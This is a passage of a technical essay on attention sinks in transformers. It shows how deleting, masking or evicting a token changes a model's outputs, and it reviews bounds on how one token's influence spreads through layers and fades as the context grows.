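Suppose a sink has weight 0.9 and value zero, and let m be the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is o = 0.1m. Zeroing the sink without renormalising subtracts 0.9 times the zero vector, so nothing changes. Deleting it with renormalisation gives

o′ = (o − 0) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 o = m

The output grows tenfold because every other token now has ten times its former weight. The sink carries no content, but its value is far from the average of the other tokens' values, and the deletion formula depends on that distance. In a large model, this can happen in most heads at once.

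The sink also affects the influence of ordinary tokens. The table compares the sink with a token that has weight 0.05 and value m. Except for the attention weights, each entry is the length of the change in output, as a multiple of the length of m.

| Score | Sink | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gradient at the full prompt | 0.09 | 0.045 |
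| Renormalised deletion | 0.9 | 0.047 |

Zeroing the ordinary token has nearly the same effect as deleting it, because about 95 per cent of the weight freed by deletion goes to the sink, whose value is zero. If we remove the sink first, the ordinary token's weight rises to 0.5, but deleting it then changes nothing because its value equals the average value of the remaining tokens.

### What happens when the first tokens are removed

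Xiao and colleagues discovered the problem while trying to run models on endless text with a KV cache of fixed size. They tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-entry cache. When the cache held only the latest tokens, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. The increase from dropping the first tokens varied widely between models. With 2,048 entries, perplexity rose from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B.

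The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5.60 when line breaks replaced them. Recomputing all keys and values from the recent tokens alone also worked nearly as well as keeping the first four, although it is much slower. Recomputation makes the oldest remaining token the first one, so it attends only to itself and can become a new sink. Eviction doesn't create a new sink, because the remaining tokens' keys and values were computed when another token was first.

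Deleting the first token from the text also moves the second token into first position. In a model with rotary encoding, this gives the same result as masking the first token at every layer, because the remaining tokens all come after the gap and the distances between them stay the same.

The table gives the average loss per token in nats, with Xiao and colleagues' perplexities converted.

| Model and source | Operation | Loss before | Loss after |
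|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (Xiao and colleagues) | evicting the first four tokens | 1.69 | 8.55 |
| 120M parameters, start marker always first in training (Barbero and colleagues) | cutting the marker | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| 120M parameters, no fixed first token in training (Barbero and colleagues) | cutting the marker | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Peng and colleagues) | cutting the marker | 2.66 | 2.79 |
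| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (Peng and colleagues) | cutting the marker | 2.44 | 2.39 |

Deleting the first token usually does damage because of the token's position, but training can tie the sink to one particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the beginning-of-sequence marker always first. Removing the marker reduced the share of sink heads from 91 per cent to almost zero, and no other token took over as the sink. In a model trained without a fixed first token, the share was 65 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect in models with 160 million parameters. With no initial tokens in the cache, an ordinary model had a perplexity of 28, while one trained with a dedicated sink token had a perplexity of 1,235. Restoring only the sink token brought the second model's perplexity down to 18.

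Llama-3.1-8B behaves more like a model that recognises the position. Peng and colleagues found that removing its marker weakened the sink only in the first two layers. In Mistral, removing the marker cut the share of sink heads from 87 to 2 per cent, yet the loss improved slightly. They attribute this to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window, since the marker soon falls outside the window. Losing a sink is evidently not always harmful, although their test texts had at most 64 tokens and the effect could differ in long prompts.

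Other kinds of model can be less fragile. Masked diffusion models generate text by repeatedly filling in blanks, with attention running in both directions. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), their sinks move around during generation, and hiding the main ones does little harm.

### Why models learn sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information from different tokens, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a sink with a small value vector slows this mixing. To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' hidden states changed. The effect spread much further when the start marker was missing. They also trained small models on contexts of different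 lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths.

The Gemma experiment implies that deleting the first token can increase the influence of all the others. It is good evidence of what a sink does in a trained model, but weaker evidence of why training produces sinks.

Sun and colleagues propose instead that a sink is a learned gate that lets a head ignore distant text when only nearby tokens matter. They trained 7B models from scratch, and 46 per cent of heads in their standard model had a sink. When they counted the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens, the share fell to 13 per cent with no loss of quality. Under the over-mixing explanation, we would expect the share to rise, because those positions have the most tokens to mix. Raising the maximum context length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share only from 42 to 46 per cent.

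They then gave each head an explicit gate computed from the current hidden state, and the share of sink heads dropped to 6 per cent. Gates with fixed settings left it at 41 per cent. This is strong evidence that sinks work as input-dependent switches. Switching heads off could still help partly because it avoids over-mixing. Under either explanation, deleting the sink switches the heads back on.

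In a causal model, the first token's hidden state never depends on any other token, so it can't store information from other tokens for the model to use later. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions such storage as another interpretation of attention sinks.

### Softmax with a null option

A head wouldn't need a sink if it could attend to nothing. One way to allow this is to add a positive constant c to the softmax denominator. Evan Miller proposed c = 1 in 2023. The open-weight gpt-oss models learn a separate constant for each head. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design.

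Let Z = c + Σ_i e_i, so that token i has weight a_i = e_i / Z and the null option has weight a_∅ = c / Z. Deleting token j removes e_j but leaves c in place, so the new denominator is again Z(1 − a_j), and

o′ = (o − a_j v_j) / (1 − a_j)

This formula has the same form as the ordinary one, except that the tokens' weights now sum to 1 − a_∅. The null option acts like an extra token with value zero that can't be deleted. Since 1 − a_j can't be smaller than a_∅, deleting token j multiplies the other tokens' contributions by at most 1/a_∅. If the null option has a weight of 0.9, this factor is at most about 1.11, compared with 10 for deleting an ordinary sink of the same weight.

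A component shared by all the values no longer cancels. If every value equals m, deletion changes the output by

o′ − o = −[a_j a_∅ / (1 − a_j)] m

With ordinary softmax this change would be zero. As the null option's weight approaches 1, the change approaches −a_j m, the effect of zeroing. The bound that uses the largest distance between two values still holds, provided we count the zero vector as one of the values.

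A null option limits the damage only if the model uses it in place of the first token. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with c = 1, and it still relied partly on initial tokens. Its perplexity fell from 19.9 to 18.0 when the cache kept four initial entries instead of one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may also still rely on its start marker.

### Gated attention

Another approach is to multiply the head's output by a gate g, which is computed from the query's hidden state. The gate is either a number between 0 and 1 or a vector of such numbers. If the layer's inputs are held fixed, deleting a token doesn't change g. So if the deletion changes the head's output from o to o′, the gated output changes by g (o′ − o), multiplied entry by entry if g is a vector. When g is close to 0, even a tenfold increase in o has little effect on the gated output.

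*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 15-billion-parameter models trained with and without such gates. The gates reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. At those average weights, deleting the first token would multiply the other tokens' contributions by about 1.9 without gates and 1.05 with them. Deleting it is therefore much less likely to have a large effect with gates, though these figures describe attention, not the result of a deletion.

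### How to score the first token

Attribution methods can give a sink opposite rankings. Attention weights rank it at the top, zeroing ranks it near the bottom, and renormalised deletion can rank it at the top again. Ran-Milo lists distorted interpretations of attention among the practical drawbacks of sinks. Renormalised deletion does measure a real effect, but a high score for a start marker would mislead a user who wants to know which words an answer came from.

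If the model always puts such a marker first, the simplest remedy is to keep the marker in every run and not score it. This loses little, because the marker is the same in every prompt. But Peng and colleagues note that some models, including Qwen and Pythia, don't add one. The first token is then part of the text, and not scoring it could hide the influence of an important word, such as "Not" at the start of an instruction.

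Replacing the first token instead of deleting it can separate the effect of its content from its role as a sink. In Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-2-13B, evicting the first four tokens raised the loss by 6.86 nats, but replacing them with line breaks raised it by only 0.04, so their content accounted for less than 1 per cent of the increase. Those tokens were the opening of a long book, though, and the first words of a short prompt may matter much more. Putting a neutral token in front of the prompt before deleting anything should also help separate the two effects, provided that the model accepts it as a sink.

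## How does the change spread through later layers?

The exact formula for a head's output holds only if the head's inputs stay fixed, and from the second layer on they change. Suppose we mask the token at position c in every layer. Positions before c could never attend to it, so their hidden states stay the same in every layer. In the first layer, each later position loses one term from its attention averages, which changes its hidden state slightly. In the second layer, each later position loses the term for c again, but its query has also changed slightly, and so have the keys and values of the other later positions it attends to. Each further layer passes on these changes and adds new ones.

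We write δ_l(i) for the length of the change that masking the token causes in the hidden state i positions later, after l layers. Before the first layer, δ_0(i) = 0 because masking doesn't change the later tokens' embeddings. To bound δ_l(i) in terms of the changes after layer l − 1, we need to know how much each component of a layer can enlarge a change in its input.

### How much each component can enlarge a change

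The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y. If K is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. When one function feeds into another, we can multiply their constants to get a bound for the pair, and when a network adds the outputs of two functions, we can add them. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, bound whole transformers with these two rules, although the result can be astronomically loose. For a matrix W, the constant is its spectral norm ‖W‖.

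Normalisation rescales a vector to length √d, where d is its number of entries. (Some versions subtract the mean first.) This can greatly enlarge the difference between two short vectors. For example, the vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart, but normalisation turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which are 2 apart. The distance has grown by a factor of 141. Shorter vectors can give larger factors, so no finite bound holds for all inputs. Xiang therefore assumes that every vector has length at least r after any subtraction of the mean, and proves that the factor is then at most 2√d/r.

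The 2 in this constant is unnecessary. Shortening every vector outside a ball of radius r to length r moves it to the nearest point of the ball, and this never increases the distance between two vectors. Scaling up from length r to √d then multiplies distances by √d/r, so the constant is √d/r, which the example above attains. We keep the 2 below to match Xiang's formulas.

The assumption looks mild for most layers, because the smallest r that Xiang measured in a trained Pythia-160m makes 2√d/r about 8. Implementations also add a small number ε to the mean squared entry before dividing, which gives a finite constant without any assumption. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) uses the resulting bound, the largest learned gain divided by √ε. But with a gain of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 316.

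Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices that produce queries, keys and values from a normalised hidden state. After the output projection W_O, token j's value vector becomes W_O v_j, which has length at most V = √d ‖W_O W_V‖. It changes by at most ρ times the change in token j's hidden state, where ρ = 2√d ‖W_O W_V‖ / r. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by √d_h, so when only the query changes, the score changes by at most the size of that change times the length of the key, divided by √d_h. Normalisation limits the lengths of both queries and keys, so when only one of the two hidden states changes, the score changes by at most a constant λ times the change in that state.

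Softmax then turns changes in scores into changes in attention weights. Xiang bounds the total change in the weights, Σ_j |a′_j − a_j|, by twice the weighted average of the score changes |s′_j − s_j|. The average uses the softmax weights at whichever point between the old and new scores makes it largest. A token that has little attention throughout therefore adds little to the bound, even if its score changes a lot.

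Emadi has an exact result for small changes. If no score moves by more than a small amount η, the total change in the weights can reach θη and no more, where

θ = 4 max p(1 − p)

and the maximum runs over every way of choosing a group of tokens, with p as the group's total weight. Take weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first token alone has half the weight, so θ is 1. Raising its score by 0.01 and lowering the other two by 0.01 changes the weights by about 0.005, −0.003 and −0.002, and the sizes of these changes add up to 0.01.

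θ depends on how evenly the attention can be split between two groups of tokens. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven but still give θ = 1. If one token has a weight of 0.9, θ is only 0.36. A strong attention sink therefore makes a head's weights less sensitive to changes in the scores. Deleting the sink redistributes its weight and can also make the remaining weights more sensitive to such changes.

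Emadi tracked θ through the early training of three 774-million-parameter models. The average weight of a query's most attended token rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median θ in every sampled layer stayed at 0.995 or higher. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the θ estimates was between 0.26 and 0.58, and the largest attention weights approached 0.9. Attention had become more concentrated without becoming less sensitive for most queries. But the runs ended after 131 million tokens, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models with strong sinks.

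For a change of any size, we can safely assume only that θ ≤ 1, because the weights may be evenly split at some point during the change. Emadi uses the same argument to get from small changes to large ones.

The feed-forward layer, together with the normalisation before it, has a constant μ equal to the product of its two matrices' spectral norms, the constant of its nonlinear function, and 2√d/r. This formula doesn't cover the gated feed-forward layers in many current models, which multiply the outputs of two linear maps entry by entry. Those layers still have a finite constant that could replace μ, because normalisation bounds their input. The residual addition contributes 1, since it carries the old change forward unaltered.

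| Component | Largest enlargement of a change |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | 2√d / r |
| Projected value, from its token's state | ρ = 2√d ‖W_O W_V‖ / r |
| Attention score, from the query's or the key's state | λ = 2d ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ / (r √d_h) |
| Softmax, from the largest score change to the total weight change | 1 |
| Feed-forward layer with its normalisation | μ |
| Residual addition around an update with constant K | 1 + K |

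### Why self-attention needs bounded inputs

It would be convenient to have a single constant for the whole attention step. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that without a limit on the inputs there isn't one. Their proof is short if every token's state is a single number. Suppose the score between two tokens is their product and each value is the token's state itself. A token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it attends to all of them equally and its output is their mean. If we move this token slightly, its scores change in proportion to the other tokens' positions, and the output starts to move towards the tokens on one side. The rate at which the output moves is

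variance of the inputs + 1/n

With three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, this is 67. With tokens at 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread further apart.

Attention has no finite constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but bounding them gives it a finite constant that depends on the bound. In a transformer, the normalisation before attention supplies this bound. Normalisation itself has no finite constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily small, and the assumption about r handles that case.

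The constant for bounded inputs can also grow with the number of tokens. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that one causally masked head with inputs no longer than R has a constant of at most

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

where A = W_Kᵀ W_Q / √d_h. For fixed R this grows like √n. They also prove, for attention without a mask, that some inputs really do reach growth of this order at any realistic length. For extremely long inputs they give another bound that doesn't depend on n but is exponential in R².

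Castin and colleagues measured how strongly an attention layer responds to very small changes in its input, using real text passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the response was less extreme, growing roughly like the fourth root of the passage length n. In trained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also had longer vectors after normalisation.

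The √n comes from how they measure a change. Castin and colleagues combine the changes at all positions into one length by taking the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose 100 tokens all give their whole attention to one token. If that token's value moves by 1, each of the 100 outputs moves by 1, and the combined length is √100 = 10. Emadi instead records only the change at the worst-affected position, which is 1 here, and gets a bound with no length factor:

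‖W_O‖ Σ_h [ ‖W_V‖ + 2R² ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖W_V‖ / √d_h ]

The sum is over heads, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. The first term in the brackets accounts for changes in the values with the attention weights held fixed, and the second accounts for changes in the attention weights. The R² in the second term plays the same role as the variance in Kim and colleagues' proof.

Emadi's measure is better suited to next-token prediction, where we care about a single position. But its value is the same whether one token out of a thousand changes or all thousand change by that amount, so a bound based on it leaves out the averaging that makes a single token's effect small. To keep that averaging in the bound, we have to follow each position separately.

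### A bound from one layer to the next

Xiang does this for two different prompts of at most P tokens, each followed by the same text. Let i count positions after the prompt, and let δ_l(i) be the difference between the two runs there. Then

δ_l(i) ≤ K₁ δ_{l−1}(i) + (K₂ / i) Σ_{j=1}^{i} δ_{l−1}(j) + K₃ P / i

The first term is the change at the same position one layer down. The second is the average change over the shared text up to that position, which accounts for changes relayed through that text. The third is the direct term, which accounts for queries that attend to the prompt itself.

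The derivation splits a head's output at position i into a part from the prompt, with total weight π, and a part from the shared text, with total weight 1 − π. If the logit spread is at most S, each of n visible tokens has weight at most e^S / n. Position i sees i tokens, so the P prompt tokens have total weight π of at most P e^S / i. Changing the prompt can change the average of the prompt's values and shift weight between the prompt and the shared text. Xiang bounds the combined effect by 3V P e^S / i.

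For the shared text, rescale its weights to sum to 1, and call them b_j. Both runs now average over the same i tokens, but their values and weights may differ. The difference in values contributes at most

ρ Σ_j b_j δ_{l−1}(j) ≤ ρ (e^S / i) Σ_j δ_{l−1}(j)

The weights differ because the scores do. The score between the query at i and the key at j changes by at most λ[δ_{l−1}(i) + δ_{l−1}(j)]. The softmax bound turns this into a change in the output of at most

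2λV [ δ_{l−1}(i) + (e^S / i) Σ_j δ_{l−1}(j) ]

The residual connection then adds δ_{l−1}(i) itself, and the feed-forward step enlarges everything by at most 1 + μ. Collecting the terms gives

K₁ = (1 + μ)(1 + 2λV)

K₂ = (1 + μ) e^S (ρ + 2λV)

K₃ = 3(1 + μ) e^S V

With several heads, V, ρ and λV stand for sums over the heads, and S for the largest spread in any of them. (Xiang states the constants with a bound on the scores that holds for every input, and notes that the spread can replace it.)

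Emadi's result lets us replace 2λV with λV in the first constant, K₁. A change in the query's state moves every score by at most λδ_{l−1}(i), and the total change in the softmax weights is then at most λδ_{l−1}(i), rather than twice that.

K₁ is at least 1 in either version, so the bound at a given position never shrinks from one layer to the next. A real layer can shrink the change, for example if the output of its feed-forward part cancels it. The bound doesn't account for this because Lipschitz constants limit the size of each contribution but not its direction.

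### The bound for one masked token

Xiang compares whole prompts and doesn't treat the masking of a single token, so the adaptation here is our own. The tokens before position c now count as shared text, since both runs contain them at the same positions. Their hidden states are identical in the two runs, so they add nothing to the sum over changed tokens. They still receive attention weight, which reduces the effect of the tokens that changed.

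The query at position c + i sees c + i tokens in the full run and c + i − 1 in the masked run. To compare the two attention outputs, go through an intermediate step: remove the token from the full run's softmax but keep all the other queries, keys and values as they were. By the deletion formula, this step changes a head's output by exactly a_c times the distance between v_c and the average of the remaining values. After the output projection, the change is at most 2V a_c. The rest of the difference is between two averages over the same c + i − 1 tokens, for which the steps above still work. The result is

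δ_l(i) ≤ K₁ δ_{l−1}(i) + [K₂ / (c + i − 1)] Σ_{j=1}^{i} δ_{l−1}(j) + 2(1 + μ) e^S V / (c + i)

The last term uses a worst-case bound in place of the local influence. If we have the full run's weights and values, we can instead use the exact local influence of the token on this query in layer l, multiplied by 1 + μ. Local influence therefore adds change in every layer, and the other two terms carry forward the change from earlier layers. Those two terms are zero in the first layer.

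The same inequality applies when a token is evicted from the KV cache, but fewer positions contribute to the change. Every position that the model processed before the eviction keeps its old state, so its δ is zero in all layers. Only queries after the eviction have a direct term, and only positions after the eviction can relay the change. The inequality bounds the difference between the evicted run and the full run, but not the information about the token that remains in the old states.

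The effect of cutting the token from the text is harder to bound. With rotary encoding, the cut changes the attention scores between tokens on opposite sides of the gap even in the first layer, where the remaining tokens' hidden states are still the same in both runs. To use Xiang's theorem, we have to treat everything up to and including the deleted token as the prompt, which has c tokens in one run and c − 1 in the other. The direct term is then 3(1 + μ) e^S V c / i, with the length of the whole prefix in the numerator.

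When c and i are both 1,000, the direct term is 0.001 for masking and 3 for cutting, apart from the shared factor (1 + μ) e^S V. The figure for cutting is uninformative, because an attention output has length at most V and so can't change by more than 2V. A finer argument could use the fact that many of the rotations are tiny, but it would still have to multiply the change in scores by the query's total attention to the prefix. Cutting and masking gave similar accuracies in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so the large figure reflects a weakness of the bound more than real damage. With learned position vectors, the theorem doesn't apply to cutting, because cutting changes the later tokens' input embeddings.

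### Two layers of uniform attention

Xiang exactly solves a simple model that shows how much of a change comes directly and how much by relay, which the constants combine. In this model, every query attends equally to all the tokens it sees, and each layer adds the resulting average to the hidden state with a gain of 1. There are no feed-forward layers. We change the first token by one unit, hold this change fixed in every layer, and follow the 99th position after it, which sees 100 tokens.

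In the first layer, only the first token differs, and it has a weight of 1/100. The change is

δ_1(99) = 1/100 = 0.010

At the j-th later position the change is 1/(j + 1) by the same reasoning. In the second layer, the query averages over the first token and all these changed positions:

δ_2(99) = 0.010 + (1/100) [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100] ≈ 0.010 + 0.052 = 0.062

Of the total change of 0.062, the residual stream carried 0.010 up from layer one, and reading the first token again adds another 0.010. The later positions relay the remaining 0.042, about two thirds of the total, which includes 0.0001 that the position reads from its own changed state. Each of these 99 positions changed less than the first token did, but together they contribute more.

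The example also applies to deleting a token. If the first token starts at 1 and all the others at 0, masking the first leaves only zeros to average, so every later state is zero. The change from masking therefore equals the full run's state, and the figures are the same. Renormalisation makes no difference in this special case.

The relayed share of the change grows with distance and depth. After two layers, it is about half at the 9th later position and about three quarters at the 999th. After a third layer, the change at the 99th later position is 0.246, of which 0.030 is direct, 0.126 has passed through one relay and 0.091 through two.

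A gain of 1 is rather high. Xiang's fit to an untrained Pythia-1b gives a gain of about 0.66 for each of the first two layers and smaller gains for later layers. With a gain of 0.66 in both layers, the change at the 99th position would be 0.031, and relay would still account for 58 per cent of it.

Xiang also measured the two paths in Pythia-160m, using 100 pairs of prompts that differed by a word, a paraphrase, a translation or the whole sentence. The same continuations followed both prompts in a pair. The table shows how much of the squared change about 1,000 tokens after the prompt came from reading the continuation rather than the prompt.

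| After layer | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 73% | 41% |
| 3 | 87% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 56% |
| 11 | 97% | 53% |

The 2 and 3 per cent after the first layer can't be relay, because the continuation tokens' values are identical in that layer. Only their attention weights differ, since any attention that leaves the prompt has to go to the continuation. The same effect makes the figures for higher layers less exact. In the trained model the two parts also partly cancel at long distances, and Xiang trusts only their sum there. The untrained figures are good evidence that relay can dominate, and the trained ones make it hard to justify ignoring relay, though I wouldn't read the 53 per cent as a precise share.

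### Sums over paths

Another group of bounds starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last position's final state with respect to one token's embedding. Its norm measures the response to a very small change in that embedding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, bound it by a sum over paths from the token to the last position. In each layer, a path either stays where it is or moves to a later position that attends to the current one. The bound has the form

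‖Jacobian‖ ≤ C Σ_{paths} ā⁽¹⁾ ā⁽²⁾ … ā⁽ᴸ⁾

For a step from j to k, the factor ā is k's attention weight on j divided by a constant for the normalisation, plus 1 if the path stays in place. In a later paper on attention sinks, Barbero and colleagues extend this to several heads by adding their weights.

In the two-layer example, there are 100 paths from the first token to the 99th later position, one for each position the path can pass through after layer one. With no normalisation and C = 1, their products add up to 0.072. This is slightly more than 0.062 because the first token now attends to itself, which doubles its own change before the second layer. With three layers, there are 5,050 paths. The last token has only one path to itself, however many layers there are.

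Barbero, Banino and colleagues connect this to "over-squashing", a term from graph neural network research for the loss of information passing through a bottleneck. They argue that early tokens have more chances to reach the output. This would help explain why Gemini 1.5 was better at returning a 0 at the start of a long run of ones than a 0 at the end, where it began to fail at about 300 digits. But a larger upper bound for early tokens doesn't show that they have more influence, because the actual sensitivity can be far below the bound, and a head that attends strongly to recent tokens can outweigh many weak paths.

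These sums don't bound the effect of a deletion, because both papers treat the attention weights as fixed when they take derivatives. This keeps the formula readable, and both note that differentiating through softmax is possible but gives a much messier result. With fixed weights, a change can travel through values but can't alter where a query attends. The closest thing to deleting a token is then setting its value to zero without renormalising the other weights. The sink in the previous section has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, so a fixed-weight calculation predicts that removing it has no effect, although deleting it and renormalising makes the head's output ten times as large.

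Differentiating through softmax would still leave the second problem, that a derivative describes only a very small change. Liaw and colleagues' method would fade out the same sink by raising w from 0 to 1. The output then changes at a rate of 0.09 times the length of the other tokens' average value vector at the start and 9 times that length at the end. A bound on the derivative at the full prompt, where w = 0, misses nearly all of this change.

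Barbero and colleagues use their word swap in Gemma 7B to estimate the size of the Jacobian. Like deletion, the swap is a finite change, but it replaces a token instead of removing it.

A derivative can give a valid bound on the effect of deletion if it accounts for how the attention weights change and the bound holds at every w from 0 to 1, because we can then add up the changes over that range. Xiang's softmax bound does this by taking the worst case over all scores between the old and new ones. The recursion for a masked token needs this step only for the remaining tokens. It uses the exact formula for removing the token itself, so a weight close to 1 causes no difficulty there.

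## Does one token's influence vanish as the context grows?

In a fixed model with bounded attention scores, a single token's influence on the prediction goes to zero as the number of tokens n grows, at a rate close to 1/n. The simplest case is a head that attends equally to all n tokens. Each token then has a weight of 1/n, and deleting one moves the head's output by 1/n of the distance between that token's value and the average of the rest. The full model needs a separate proof because trained heads don't attend equally, and later layers can pass on and amplify the change. The proofs also show which conditions have to fail for a token to keep its influence in a very long context.

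### When every position attends to every other

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) considers a transformer with softmax attention, residual connections and feed-forward layers, but no normalisation. It has no causal mask, so every position attends to all n tokens. Lemma 5 states that replacing any one token other than the last changes the final hidden state at the last position by O(1/n), or at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the weights and the number of layers but not on n.

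The proof starts from bounded hidden states, which keep every attention score between −A and A for some constant A. Any two scores then differ by at most 2A, so each token's attention weight is at most e^(2A)/(n − 1). Exchanging one token can change the hidden state at its own position by a large amount in every layer, because the residual stream carries the change upwards. The change at the other positions starts at zero, and we want to show that it stays O(1/n).

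Suppose the changes at the other positions are O(1/n) after some layer. In the next layer, a head at one of these positions averages one large change, with weight O(1/n), and n − 1 changes of size O(1/n), whose weights sum to less than 1. Each part contributes O(1/n). The feed-forward layer and the residual connection multiply the result by at most a constant, so the claim also holds after the next layer.

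Hahn's written proof compares the two averages as if both runs used the same attention weights, so it omits the term that comes from the change in weights. The proof is easy to fix because the weights change by only O(1/n) in total. This follows from the softmax bound in the previous section, since the score of the exchanged token changes by a constant amount and the other scores change by O(1/n).

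Hahn applies the lemma to parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, but by the lemma, the model's final states for the original and flipped strings get closer as n grows, and so do its predicted probabilities. Hahn takes random strings that can end only after an even number of 1s, and shows that the model's loss in predicting the next symbol converges to the loss it could achieve from symbol frequencies alone. A recurrent network can track parity by flipping its hidden state each time it reads a 1.

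The lemma does not rule out a transformer that puts slightly more probability on the right answer, by a margin that shrinks with n. Hahn notes that proving accuracy limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would have settled a then-open problem in complexity theory.

### A bound with explicit constants

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, work out the constant for in-context learning, where a model gets a prompt of worked examples and predicts the label of a new input. The prompt contains m − 1 examples, each an input and a label, followed by the new input, which makes 2m − 1 tokens. If two prompts differ in one example, the predictions differ by at most

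[2 / (2m − 1)] · ((1 + Γ) e^Γ)^D

Here D is the number of layers, and Γ limits how selective attention can be. The matrix that combines queries and keys has a spectral norm of at most Γ/2, and token vectors have length at most 1, so every attention score lies between −Γ/2 and Γ/2. In a prompt of n tokens, no token's attention weight can therefore exceed e^Γ/n. The value and feed-forward matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, and the model has no residual connections, normalisation or causal mask.

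The proof adds up the lengths of the changes at all positions. Each layer multiplies this total by at most (1 + Γ)e^Γ, where the 1 accounts for changes in the values and the Γ for changes in the attention weights. A position whose own token stayed the same gets at most a 1/n share of the total. The 2 in the formula is the farthest a token can move inside a ball of radius 1. An example has two tokens that can each move this far, so the safe constant for a whole example is 4.

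The factor for depth grows quickly. With Γ = 1, it is 5.4 for one layer and about 670 million for twelve.

Li and colleagues show that the exponential in Γ is more than an artefact of the proof. In a one-layer example, the changed token starts out identical to the last token, and all the other tokens are at right angles to both. The score of the changed token is Γ and those of the unrelated tokens are 0, so its weight is

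1 / [2 + (n − 2) e^(−Γ)]

Once the score advantage Γ reaches log(n − 2), the output changes by at least a third as much as the token did. In a context of a million tokens, an advantage of about 13.8 is enough for one token to keep that much influence.

The last token has to be an exception, because it supplies the query and can change every score at once. For example, if half of the earlier tokens are at v and half at −v, and the last token is at 0 and attends to all of them equally, the output is 0. If the last token then moves a distance ε towards v, the output moves by at least ε/5, however many tokens there are.

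### Why a causal mask slows the decay

In a model with a causal mask, position j attends only to the first j tokens, so a token's weight there is at most a constant divided by j instead of n. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, point out that this breaks Hahn's argument. The second position averages over two tokens, so changing the first token may change the second position by half as much, the third by a third as much, and so on. These changes near the start stay the same size as the context grows, and later queries attend to the positions that hold them.

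The uniform-attention model from the previous section, with the first token again changed by one unit, shows the effect on the rate. After the first layer, the changes under a causal mask add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

With full attention, each of the other n − 1 positions changes by only 1/n, so the total change stays below 2. The second layer divides these totals by n. The table shows n times the change at the last position, which would stay constant if the change were exactly proportional to 1/n.

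| Tokens n | Two layers, full attention | Two layers, causal mask | Three layers, full attention | Three layers, causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 24.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 68 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 133 |

The change itself still goes to zero. With three layers, a causal mask and a million tokens, it is 0.00013.

The mask's effect depends on the token's position. If the changed token is at position c, only later positions can relay the change, and their first-layer changes add up to about ln(n/c). For a token halfway through the context, this is ln 2, or 0.69, at any context length. In the two-layer model with a million tokens, the product is 2.7 for that token and 15.4 for the first token.

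In trained models, later tokens can have more influence than early ones. Pasten and colleagues gave several language models sequences of 190 zeros, changed some of the zeros, and checked whether the predicted next token changed. Changes near the end affected the prediction most, and changes near the beginning had almost no effect. Uniform averaging would produce the opposite pattern.

### One logarithm for each layer after the first

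Two papers from 2026 prove bounds for causal models of any depth. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, consider an L-layer model with rotary encoding and no normalisation. They exchange one token other than the last and show that the model's output, before the final softmax, changes by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the model. From the recursion in the previous section, Xiang derives a similar bound for two prompts of at most P tokens. After t tokens of shared text, the hidden states differ by at most

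C P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

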